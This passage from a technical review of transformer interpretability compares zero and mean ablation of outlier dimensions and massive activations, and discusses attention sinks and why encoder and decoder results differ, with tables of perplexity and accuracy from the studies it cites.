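Whether two results count as "equal" also depends on how precisely they are measured. Perplexities that both round to 10.1 can differ by almost 0.01 in loss, which is more than the 0.001 to 0.006 increase in loss that Qiu, Huang and colleagues report from clipping in the runs that converged. The 7-billion-parameter experiments would not reveal an increase that small. But differences of a few thousandths could come from the random seed, so they are weak evidence that clipping does any harm, and the runs that diverged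 are much stronger evidence.

Perplexity is also an average over many predictions, so models with the same perplexity can differ in other ways. Park and colleagues' Adam and Muon models had nearly the same perplexity at first, but after both were reduced to 4 bits, only the model without outliers remained usable. Rizwan and colleagues cite a similar gap on long texts. In a test with 128,000 tokens, Qiu, Wang and colleagues' gated model scored 58.8 and their ungated model scored 31.7. The model with smaller outliers did better in both cases, so the differences that perplexity hides do not necessarily favour the standard design.

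A better way to test whether outliers serve a function is to suppress them in two models, only one of which has another mechanism that could replace them. Clipping at 10 comes close to this test. It made the standard model's training diverge but raised the gated model's loss by only 0.003. We would expect this result if outliers do something useful in a standard transformer that a gate can do instead.

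## Does ablation damage measure lost information or a disturbed computation?

All three views can explain why zeroing outlier dimensions ruins a trained model. On the information view, the model loses facts about the text. On the machinery view, it loses a working part. On the by-product view, the rest of the network has adapted to a value that was never necessary, and fails when that value is removed. To choose between these explanations, we have to separate the different effects of zeroing a dimension.

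### Three effects of one zero

Write the value of dimension $j$ on token $t$ as $x_{t,j} = m_j + v_{t,j}$, where $m_j$ is the average over many texts. Only the deviation $v_{t,j}$ can carry information about the input, because the average is always the same. Zeroing the dimension removes both parts. It also changes the number that the next RMSNorm divides by, from $r_t$ to

$$r'_t = \sqrt{r_t^2 - \frac{x_{t,j}^2}{d}},$$

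so every other dimension in the next block's input grows by the factor $r_t/r'_t$. For the first token of LLaMA2-7B, zeroing both spikes makes this factor about 160 if the other values follow a bell curve.

Of these effects, only losing the deviation removes information about the input. The other two disturb the computation even if the dimension carried no such information.

Researchers who trace which parts of a network perform a task know this problem well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) says that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later components into states they don't normally enter, and that mean ablation makes this less likely.

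The choice between zero and mean ablation matters most for units whose typical values are far from zero, and outlier dimensions are an extreme case. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on individual units, using grammar tests. In five families of models whose average activations are almost exactly zero, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

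*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. No constant contains information about the input, so any extra damage from using another one, such as zero, must come from feeding the model a misleading value.

To isolate the effect of rescaling, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron at its average while holding the final LayerNorm's divisor at its original value. For some entropy neurons, only a small fraction of the total effect remained. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), which fine-tunes GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, also concludes that such neurons act through the rescaling. Nobody appears to have applied the fixed-divisor control to outlier dimensions.

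| Intervention on dimension $j$ | Deviation $v_{t,j}$ | Average $m_j$ | Scale of the other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | gone | gone | changes |
| Set to zero, original divisor kept | gone | gone | stays |
| Set to its average | gone | stays | changes little if the deviations are small |
| Swap values between texts | wrong for the text | stays | changes little if the deviations are small |
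| Subtract the average | stays | gone | changes |

### What each view predicts

| View | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Removal, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | large harm | large harm | harm remains unless other dimensions can carry the information |
| Machinery | large harm | little harm if the part works as a constant | the model recovers by rebuilding the outlier or finding a substitute |
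| By-product | harm is possible, because the network has adapted to the value | little harm | the model recovers and nothing takes the outlier's place |

Zero ablation, by far the most common test, cannot distinguish the three views. Mean ablation separates the information view from the other two, except that a working part whose value has to change with the context would also fail under mean ablation. Retraining can separate the machinery and by-product views, but only if researchers check what the retrained model uses instead.

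### Massive activations fixed at their averages

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in two LLaMA2 models at the layer where these activations first appear, then let the rest of each model run normally. They computed the averages from 100 text sequences. The accuracy column shows the mean over five question-answering and reasoning tests, on which guessing would score about 40 per cent.

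| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, web text (C4) | Perplexity, books (PG-19) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | intact | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75 |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their averages | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94 |
| LLaMA2-13B | intact | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94 |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50 |
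| LLaMA2-13B | set to their averages | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92 |

Zeroing at most four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B destroys the model, while zeroing the same number of median-sized activations does no harm. Replacing the massive activations with constants has almost no effect, so the damage cannot come from losing their variation. This fits Sun, Canziani and colleagues' description of massive activations as "implicit parameters".

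However, this test put the averages only where the spikes already were, so later layers still had information about which tokens were first or delimiters. A stricter test would give every token the same value in these dimensions.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeats the experiment on 17 models with massive activations, using one average for first tokens and another for all later ones. The table shows WikiText perplexity for some of these models.

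| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 6.90 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
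| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |

Mean ablation does almost no harm in any of the 17 models. Zero ablation raises perplexity at least tenfold in nine of them, but by no more than about 11 per cent in the other eight. The researchers found no reliable way to predict which models it would damage. The damage tends to be worst where the spikes appear and disappear abruptly, as in LLaMA-2-7B, but Gemma-7B is an exception. In models where spikes build up over many layers, such as OPT, later blocks may restore what the ablation removes.

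The size of the damage also suggests that ablation disturbs the computation more than it removes information. A model with no information about the text could give every token the same probability, and its perplexity would equal its vocabulary size, about 33,000 for Mistral-7B and 256,000 for Gemma-7B. Setting their massive activations to zero raises both models' perplexity far above these values, so the models must be giving extremely low probabilities to the correct tokens.

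The clearest exceptions to the mean-ablation result are Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B when the text has no opening marker. Setting their massive activations to the averages raises perplexity on C4 from 14.31 to 15.25 for the 4B model and from 24.91 to 26.75 for the 12B model. In these two models, massive activations also occur on content words such as "polished" and "cold". A single average for all later tokens may fit such words badly, or the activations may carry a little information about them.

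Vision transformers give similar results. Some have extra learned tokens called "registers", which other researchers had suggested collect information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the entire vector of every register, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, changed by at most 0.2 points in four models of different sizes. This is a stronger test than fixing a few coordinates, because nothing about the current image could remain in the registers.

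### Three dimensions clamped in every layer

Li used a more drastic intervention. He clamped the three dimensions with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B, either to zero or to their median in each layer. He clamped the whole dimension between every pair of consecutive layers, so later layers could not restore the spikes. The table shows the cross-entropy and the average share of attention on the first token.

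| Model | Attention to first token, intact | Clamped | Cross-entropy, intact | Clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping three random dimensions instead raised the cross-entropy by at most 0.18.

In Llama-3-8B, the attention sink collapsed and the attention it had received spread over the text, while the shares of attention that tokens give to themselves and to the previous token hardly changed. Li's measure of how far attention can temporarily amplify differences between tokens rose from 1.41 to 7.44, which he takes as evidence that the sink normally damps such differences. The cross-entropy was again worse than guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which would give about 11.8 for Llama-3.

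GPT-2 and Pythia-410m kept their sinks but still lost most of their ability to predict, so the damage in these models can't come from losing the sink. Li attributes the difference between them and Llama-3-8B to architecture. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and rotary position embeddings throughout, whereas the other two use LayerNorm. But the three models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't establish which difference matters, and the sample was only eight sequences.

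Zeroing GPT-2's massive activations a single time raised its perplexity by half a per cent, but when Li clamped the dimensions everywhere, perplexity rose about 90-fold. One possible reason is that later layers rebuild the spikes after a single intervention. Another is that Li clamped the dimensions on every token. Timkey and van Schijndel found that three dimensions, probably the same ones, account for 81 per cent of the average cosine similarity between random tokens in GPT-2's layer 11. These dimensions must therefore also hold large values on ordinary tokens, which the clamp removes.

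Median ablation keeps a typical value on ordinary tokens but still removes the spike on the first token. If it did much less harm than zero ablation, the damage in GPT-2 would come mostly from losing a constant on ordinary tokens. Li gives only one set of numbers for the two versions, so we can't compare them.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) seems to contradict Li's result for that model. It reports that zeroing the three columns of each key matrix that multiply the massive coordinates shrinks the sink, while zeroing three random columns has almost no effect. Rescaling could explain the difference. Editing the key matrix leaves the rest of the first token's vector at its usual scale, but clamping the stream increases the normalized values in its other coordinates. Those coordinates also contain position information in GPT-2, so the larger values might be enough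 to sustain the sink. Repeating Li's experiment with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed would test this.

### Weakening the first token's fixed direction

The interventions so far either keep a spike or remove it, but Shi and colleagues tried steps in between in Qwen3-4B. They argue that the first token's nearly fixed direction makes attention too rigid, so they masked part of what the attention blocks read from that token in every layer after the spike appears. They chose the dimensions with the largest RMSNorm weights and varied the share they masked. Each score is an average over five benchmarks, measured after the same kind of instruction fine-tuning.

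| Share of dimensions masked | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask present during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.43 | |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that moderately weakening the sink helps and removing it hurts, but the harm is much clearer than the benefit. With everything masked, the model scores close to chance on four of the five tests. Partial masking gains at most half a point on average, and without further training it slightly lowers all five scores they report for Llama-3.1-8B.

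Partial masking also probably doesn't weaken the spike itself. Masking random dimensions lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 86.69 to 57.52 per cent, while masking the dimensions with the largest activations lowered it to 29.10. If masking 70 per cent of the dimensions by weight had removed the largest activations too, it should have done similar damage. The largest RMSNorm weights therefore probably belong mostly to other dimensions. If so, attention needs the first token's spikes but not most of its ordinary coordinates. Still, Shi and colleagues' attention maps show a weaker sink under partial masking, so the ordinary coordinates must contribute to it.

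The full mask is good evidence on whether the damage comes from lost information. Qwen3-4B has no special opening marker, so its first token is the first piece of the prompt. Hiding that token from attention after the early layers should remove very little information, yet the average score falls by 26.5 points. When the model is fine-tuned with the full mask, it recovers about 92 per cent of that loss. We would expect this if the trained weights depend on a fixed reference point that the model can largely learn to replace.

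*BOS Summary* (2026) changes what the first token can attend to at a single layer, so that its vector depends on the input. In several multimodal models, this shifted attention from the first token to the prompt and improved performance. A completely fixed first token is therefore not essential, even if removing it harms a model that has one.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that the damage from an ablation depends heavily on the replacement value. Its small model learned a task in which some tokens should receive no update, and those tokens gave 99.29 per cent of their attention to a sink. Setting the sink's value vector to zero left a mean squared error of only 0.019. Sending the attention to other tokens raised the error to 0.144, and giving the sink an ordinary token's value raised it to 0.500. Zeroing does little harm here because the sink's value must already be close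 to zero for those tokens to receive no update. Zeroing a massive activation is a much larger change, since its normal value is thousands of units from zero.

### Large in similarity scores, small in predictions

Timkey and van Schijndel question whether the most conspicuous dimensions matter much to a model's behaviour at all. They started from cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two hidden states $x$ and $y$, which splits into one contribution per dimension:

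$$\cos(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{x_i\,y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|} .$$

In XLNet's last layer, dimension 667 averages 180.0. The other 767 dimensions average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so together they have a length of about 21. Two unrelated tokens look almost identical because both have a large value in dimension 667, which contributes 97 per cent of the average similarity. In BERT's layer 11, a single dimension contributes 88 per cent, and the remaining dimensions explain less than 5 per cent of the variation in similarity between pairs of tokens.

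To compare this with behaviour, they zeroed one dimension $i$ in one layer and measured how much the predictions changed:

$$I(i) = \text{average of } D_{\text{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, P_{x_i=0}\big) \text{ over 10,000 predictions.}$$

Here $P$ is the model's intact prediction and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They did this for each of the last four layers and divided both measures by their totals to get each dimension's share of similarity and of influence. The dimensions that dominated similarity had a negligible share of influence in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT.

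This is compatible with the severe damage that other researchers report, because Timkey and van Schijndel changed only one late layer at a time and zeroed dimensions individually. Zeroing BERT's outliers does little harm in the last layer alone but great harm in all twelve, and removing two dimensions together can do more damage than the sum of removing each separately.

A dimension can also have far more influence than any other and still have a small share of the total. If one dimension has 50 times the influence of each of the other 767, its share is only $50/817$, or about 6 per cent, which looks small beside an 88 per cent share of similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel acknowledge that zeroing these dimensions often changes predictions more than zeroing others.

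Their method also avoids some of the damage that ablation usually causes. They zeroed a dimension by setting LayerNorm's weight and bias for it to zero. In GPT-2's final layer, this removes the dimension after normalization, so the others keep their scale. The result is good evidence that the unembedding matrix makes little use of what those dimensions contain, but it doesn't show what the middle layers do with them. The other dimensions hold a lot of information about word meaning. Giving every dimension the same average and variance made similarity scores agree better with human judgements in almost every layer.

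Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that ablation damage can mislead in the same way as similarity scores. Researchers often rank a sparse autoencoder's features by how much the loss rises when they remove one. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, massive activations put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. The autoencoder can rebuild that direction from several features that each point partly in other directions, as long as those other components cancel.

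Removing one such feature breaks the cancellation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important feature that lay outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage. They also retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match after retraining, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. The features whose removal did the most damage were therefore mostly accidents of training.

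### The experiments that nobody has run

Several of the best-known results lack a mean-ablation test. Kovaleva and colleagues and Puccetti and colleagues only zeroed BERT's outliers, Zhao and colleagues muted T5's, and Macocco and colleagues zeroed those in the last layer of large decoders. The success of mean ablation on massive activations doesn't settle these cases, because the other outliers vary much more than massive activations do.

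BERT would be the easiest place to start. Let $m_j$ now be the average output of a given LayerNorm in dimension $j$. Three edits to the same two parameters then separate the deviation from the average:

| New weight $\gamma_j$ | New bias $\beta_j$ | What the edit removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | deviation and average (the published experiment) |
| 0 | $m_j$ | deviation only |
| $\gamma_j$ | $\beta_j - m_j$ | average only |

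Researchers should make these edits in both LayerNorms of all 12 layers, repeat them on randomly chosen dimensions as a control, and measure the model's loss on masked words. They should then run each edit again with the LayerNorm means and standard deviations from the intact model, so that the edit can't change how LayerNorm rescales the activations.

If a dimension is high on full stops and low on everything else, its average can be a value it rarely takes. Swapping values between tokens from different texts would avoid this problem. Swapping only among tokens of the same kind, such as full stops or first tokens, would preserve information about the token's kind and scramble the rest. The difference in damage between the two swaps would show how much the model relies on the preserved information.

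The answer might differ between BERT's two outlier dimensions. In layer 11, dimension 381 stays well above zero on nearly every token, so its mean is close to its actual value, unlike zero. I expect mean ablation in that layer to do much less harm than zero ablation. Dimension 308 varies far more in the last layer of a fine-tuned model, so holding it constant could remove information that the model uses.

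Retraining has to follow mean ablation, which cannot distinguish a useful constant from one the network has merely adapted to. BERT's recovery on GLUE does not show that no information was lost, because the tasks are too easy to reveal every loss. A better test would continue the original pre-training on three copies of the model: one with the outlier dimensions held at zero, one with random dimensions held at zero, and one unedited.

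If the loss stays higher, the dimensions provided something that the model can't replace. If the loss recovers while other dimensions become outliers, the model needs the function but not those particular dimensions. Vemula interprets the outliers in his protected stream this way, though that stream could have inherited them. If the loss recovers and no outlier or other substitute appears, the by-product view is right for that model.

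A substitute that works in one model may not work in another. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* tested the learned key and value that had prevented massive activations in small GPT-2 models. They failed to do so in a newly trained 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where the largest activation was 1,512 with them and 1,416 without. Attention went to the extra key for a few layers and then returned to the first token. So researchers need to check which mechanism a retrained model uses, and then ablate that mechanism too.

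## Do encoders and decoders show one phenomenon or several?

Ablating outlier dimensions seems to have opposite effects in encoders and decoders. When Puccetti and colleagues zeroed BERT's outlier dimensions, the model predicted common words more often. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed the last-layer outliers of large decoders, most of the models predicted common words less often. Macocco and colleagues noticed the conflict and suggested that the type of model or the rule for identifying outliers might explain it, but tested neither explanation. The two teams also edited different layers, and the models had different training objectives.

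### Opposite shifts in predicted words

The table gives the full decoder results. A higher slope means a stronger preference for common tokens. Surprisal is the negative log probability of the correct token, so lower is better.

| Model | Slope, intact | Slope, outliers zeroed | Median surprisal, intact | Median surprisal, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 1.35 | 0.74 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
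| Mistral-7B | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.24 | 0.64 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 1.22 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| OPT-13B | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-9B | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| StableLM-12B | 1.27 | 1.72 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

Heavier damage can't fully explain why BERT falls back on common words. Qwen-14B and StableLM-12B end up with almost the same median surprisal, but Qwen-14B's slope falls and StableLM-12B's rises.

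The evidence from encoders is less precise. Puccetti and colleagues show the shift in a scatter plot without reporting a slope, so we can't compare its size with the decoders'. In RoBERTa, the shift comes mainly from the special token that marks the end of a segment, which looks more like a malfunction than a bias toward common words.

BERT's errors also suggest that it no longer uses the context well. With both outlier dimensions zeroed, it replaced a hidden adjective with another adjective only 35 per cent of the time, with a noun 16 per cent of the time, and with a punctuation mark 10 per cent of the time.

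### Where the edit happens

The two results stop conflicting if a prediction has two parts, a constant preference for common words and the evidence from the context. Write the logit of token $t$ as

$$\text{logit}_t = k\,b_t + c\,e_t ,$$

where $b_t$ is the constant preference, $e_t$ is the support from the context, and $k = c = 1$ in the intact model. Lowering $c$ moves predictions towards common words, and lowering $k$ moves them away.

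In an example with invented numbers, $b_t$ is 4 for "the" and 0 for "castle", and the context adds 3 to "the" and 9 to "castle". "Castle" then scores higher, 9 to 7. If damage cuts the contextual part to a third, "the" scores higher, 5 to 3.

The ablation in BERT probably lowers $c$. It disturbs the computation in all 12 layers but doesn't change the LayerNorm in BERT's prediction head, the final block that turns hidden states into logits. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this LayerNorm's bias makes common words more likely. The damaged BERT therefore keeps its constant preference for common words but has less information from context to offset it. In the decoders, Macocco and colleagues instead removed dimensions that supply this preference.

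Two other experiments help separate the effect of where the edit is made from the effect of model type. Kobayashi and colleagues removed the final bias from BERT and GPT-2, and Yu, Wang and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B.

| Place of the edit | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the network | BERT, outliers zeroed in all layers: more common words | Llama-7B, super weight removed: more common words |
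| Just before the logits | BERT, final bias removed: fewer common words | GPT-2, final bias removed, and five large decoders, outliers zeroed: fewer common words |

The direction of the shift follows the rows, so neither the type of model nor the training objective seems to be responsible. Both objectives also reward a constant preference for common words. BERT's training hides tokens at random, so "the" is the right answer about as often as it occurs in the text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that when they weakened the bias by a suitable amount, the models generated more varied text that was still fluent, which further supports treating the two parts as separable.

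The encoder and decoder results may also differ partly because the papers chose outliers by different rules. Puccetti and colleagues kept only dimensions whose removal badly hurts accuracy, which favours dimensions the rest of the computation depends on. Macocco and colleagues required only large values in the last layer.

The four edits in the table are not directly comparable, however, because they remove different things: a bias vector, a single weight or a set of dimensions. A cleaner test would zero the same dimensions of one model, first in every layer and then only in the last, and count which words it predicts each time. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed BERT's outliers one layer at a time, but they measured accuracy and loss rather than which words the model predicted.

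StableLM-12B is an exception, because an edit in its last layer makes common words more frequent. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that its outliers carry mostly contextual evidence, since they coincide mainly with large normalization weights, which magnify differences between inputs.

### Frequency of which token?

Another difference is that Puccetti and colleagues correlated BERT's outliers with the frequency of the input token, while Macocco and colleagues correlated decoders' outliers with the frequency of the token about to be predicted. When a decoder reads "United" and predicts "States", the same hidden state corresponds to both tokens, which may differ in frequency.

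In BERT, the word at a visible position is both the input and the natural output, so ordinary text cannot separate the effect of the input word's frequency from that of the output word's. The last layer does suggest a difference between encoders and decoders, because BERT's correlations with token frequency are weak or absent there, while decoders' outliers favour common tokens. A signal about the current word and a bias towards common next words are probably different mechanisms, even though researchers describe both in terms of frequency.

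### Overlap by index, layer and token

In BERT, two of the definitions pick out the same dimensions, 308 and 381. The LayerNorm rule selects them, and Zhao and colleagues found that they varied most in the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT-base. The information and machinery views do conflict here, because they concern the same two dimensions. Most of the other high-variance dimensions that Rudman and colleagues counted in BERT emerged only during fine-tuning, so they form a separate group.

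In decoders, the last-layer outliers and the massive activations have little in common. Most last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, and Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer. The last-layer outliers are also much less extreme than the massive activations, averaging about 9 to 12 standard deviations above the mean in six of the models, 17 in Gemma-9B and 29 in OPT-13B.

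The two groups could still share a few index numbers. Researchers have already identified both groups in Llama-3-8B, so it would be a convenient model for checking this. The "outlier features" of Dettmers and colleagues are a third group. They did not overlap with massive activations in the two models that Sun, Chen and colleagues checked.

GPT-2 is the most likely case of the same dimensions having both high variance and massive activations. Its three highest-variance dimensions are the same before and after fine-tuning, and Li lists three dimensions with massive activations (138, 378 and 447). It is unconfirmed whether the two sets match. The equal counts don't prove a link, but matching indices would be strong evidence of one, because two random sets of three dimensions out of 768 would be identical only about once in 75 million draws.

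Even if the dimensions matched perfectly, each could still carry more than one kind of signal. GPT-2's massive activations are in the thousands and occur only on the first token. A decoder's sentence vector normally comes from the last token, and the largest variance that Rudman and colleagues measured before fine-tuning was 619, a standard deviation of about 25, so that variation must come from ordinary tokens rather than from the massive first-token value. Dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2B carries both kinds of signal, with a massive value on the first token and smaller topic-related values on later ones.

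Massive activations differ between decoders too. Li compared the layer where they jump in size with the layer where attention to the first token jumps. The activations jumped two layers before attention did in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia-410m, and at the same layer in Llama-3-8B. Clamping the dimensions with massive activations removed the attention sink only in Llama-3-8B.

### Does Llama-3-8B have massive activations?

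Li and Subramani (2025) seem to contradict Li (a different researcher) on Llama-3-8B. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, they studied how 25 models represent words and their grammatical endings, and reported the largest activations for several models. Values reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama-3-8B, they reached only 30 to 40, and only in the final layers.

The likely reason is their choice of tokens. They fed the models whole sentences but recorded hidden states only for target words, which in English were nouns, verbs and adjectives. Llama-3's tokenizer normally puts a special marker in the first position, where the massive activations are, and this marker is never a target word. Qwen2.5's tokenizer adds no such marker, so when a sentence begins with a noun, the massive activations are on a target word.

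Most of the other decoders fit this explanation. Li and Subramani found that nearly all the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia lay along one or two directions, and the tokenizers of all three normally add no marker. Gemma 2's tokenizer does add one, and the model's variance was not concentrated in this way. OLMo-2 is an exception, because its variance was not concentrated either, even though its tokenizer adds no marker by default. However, OLMo-2 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how large a spike can grow.

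Li and Subramani did not test whether the first token accounts for the difference. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) comes close. They pooled the hidden states of all tokens instead of selecting target words, and in the middle layers of all eight of their models, including LLaMA-3-8B, the variance lay in essentially one direction.

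A single token per text is enough to produce this. Suppose a dimension is 1,000 on the first of 100 tokens and about 0 on the rest. Its variance is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1{,}000^2 = 9{,}900$. If each of the other 4,095 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.3, their variances total about 369, so the first dimension accounts for 96 per cent of the total variance. Without the first token, its share drops to almost nothing. Leaving out that token therefore probably explains why Llama-3-8B looked so different, but repeating Li and Subramani's measurement with the token included would test this directly.

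The collapse is also a poor measure of how much information the other dimensions hold. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe still identified a word's grammatical form with 95.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.4 per cent in Llama-3-8B.

### Size and share of variance

The size of massive activations varies widely between decoders and doesn't consistently increase with model size. In the hidden states that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, the largest value was 1,264 in LLaMA2-13B, about half the largest value in LLaMA2-7B, and 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B. Qwen2.5-1.5B is far smaller than any of these models, yet its largest activation is near 8,000.

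Last-layer outliers are smaller. Chakraborty and colleagues measured each dimension's share of the total variance in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The largest dimension held about 9 per cent on average, ranging from 1 to 17 per cent across models, and the top five together held about 19 per cent. If 4,096 dimensions shared the variance equally, each would hold 0.024 per cent, so even 1 per cent is about 40 times an equal share.

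The standard deviations that Zhao and colleagues reported for a fine-tuned BERT-base imply that dimension 308 holds about 9 per cent of the last-layer variance, assuming that their typical dimension represents the other 766. By this measure, BERT's last layer is in the same range as the last layers of recent decoders, which differ much more from the decoders' own middle layers than from BERT's last layer.

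Chakraborty and colleagues also clipped the five highest-variance dimensions to within 3 standard deviations of their means. They found that this did not change the models' ranking on two measures of how widely variance is spread, and concluded that outliers do not drive those measures. But the clipping threshold depends on each dimension's own standard deviation, so clipping removes rare spikes and barely affects a dimension that varies strongly on every token. The result fits the absence of massive activations in the last layer, but it does little to show that high-variance dimensions are unimportant.

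Apart from the overlap in BERT, the evidence favours several phenomena over one, and the three views partly describe different objects:

| Class of outlier | Where it occurs | What it correlates with | View that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme LayerNorm parameters in encoders | the same dimensions in most layers, on most tokens | frequency of the input token, attention received | undecided between information and machinery, because nobody has published a mean ablation |
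| High variance after fine-tuning | last-layer sentence vectors of encoders and decoders | task label | information |
| Last-layer outliers in decoders | last layer, on at least half of all inputs | frequency of the predicted token | machinery, in five of eight models |
| Massive activations | mostly middle layers of decoders, on the first token and sometimes delimiters | attention sinks, and hardly at all the content of the text | machinery for their function, by-product for their extreme size |
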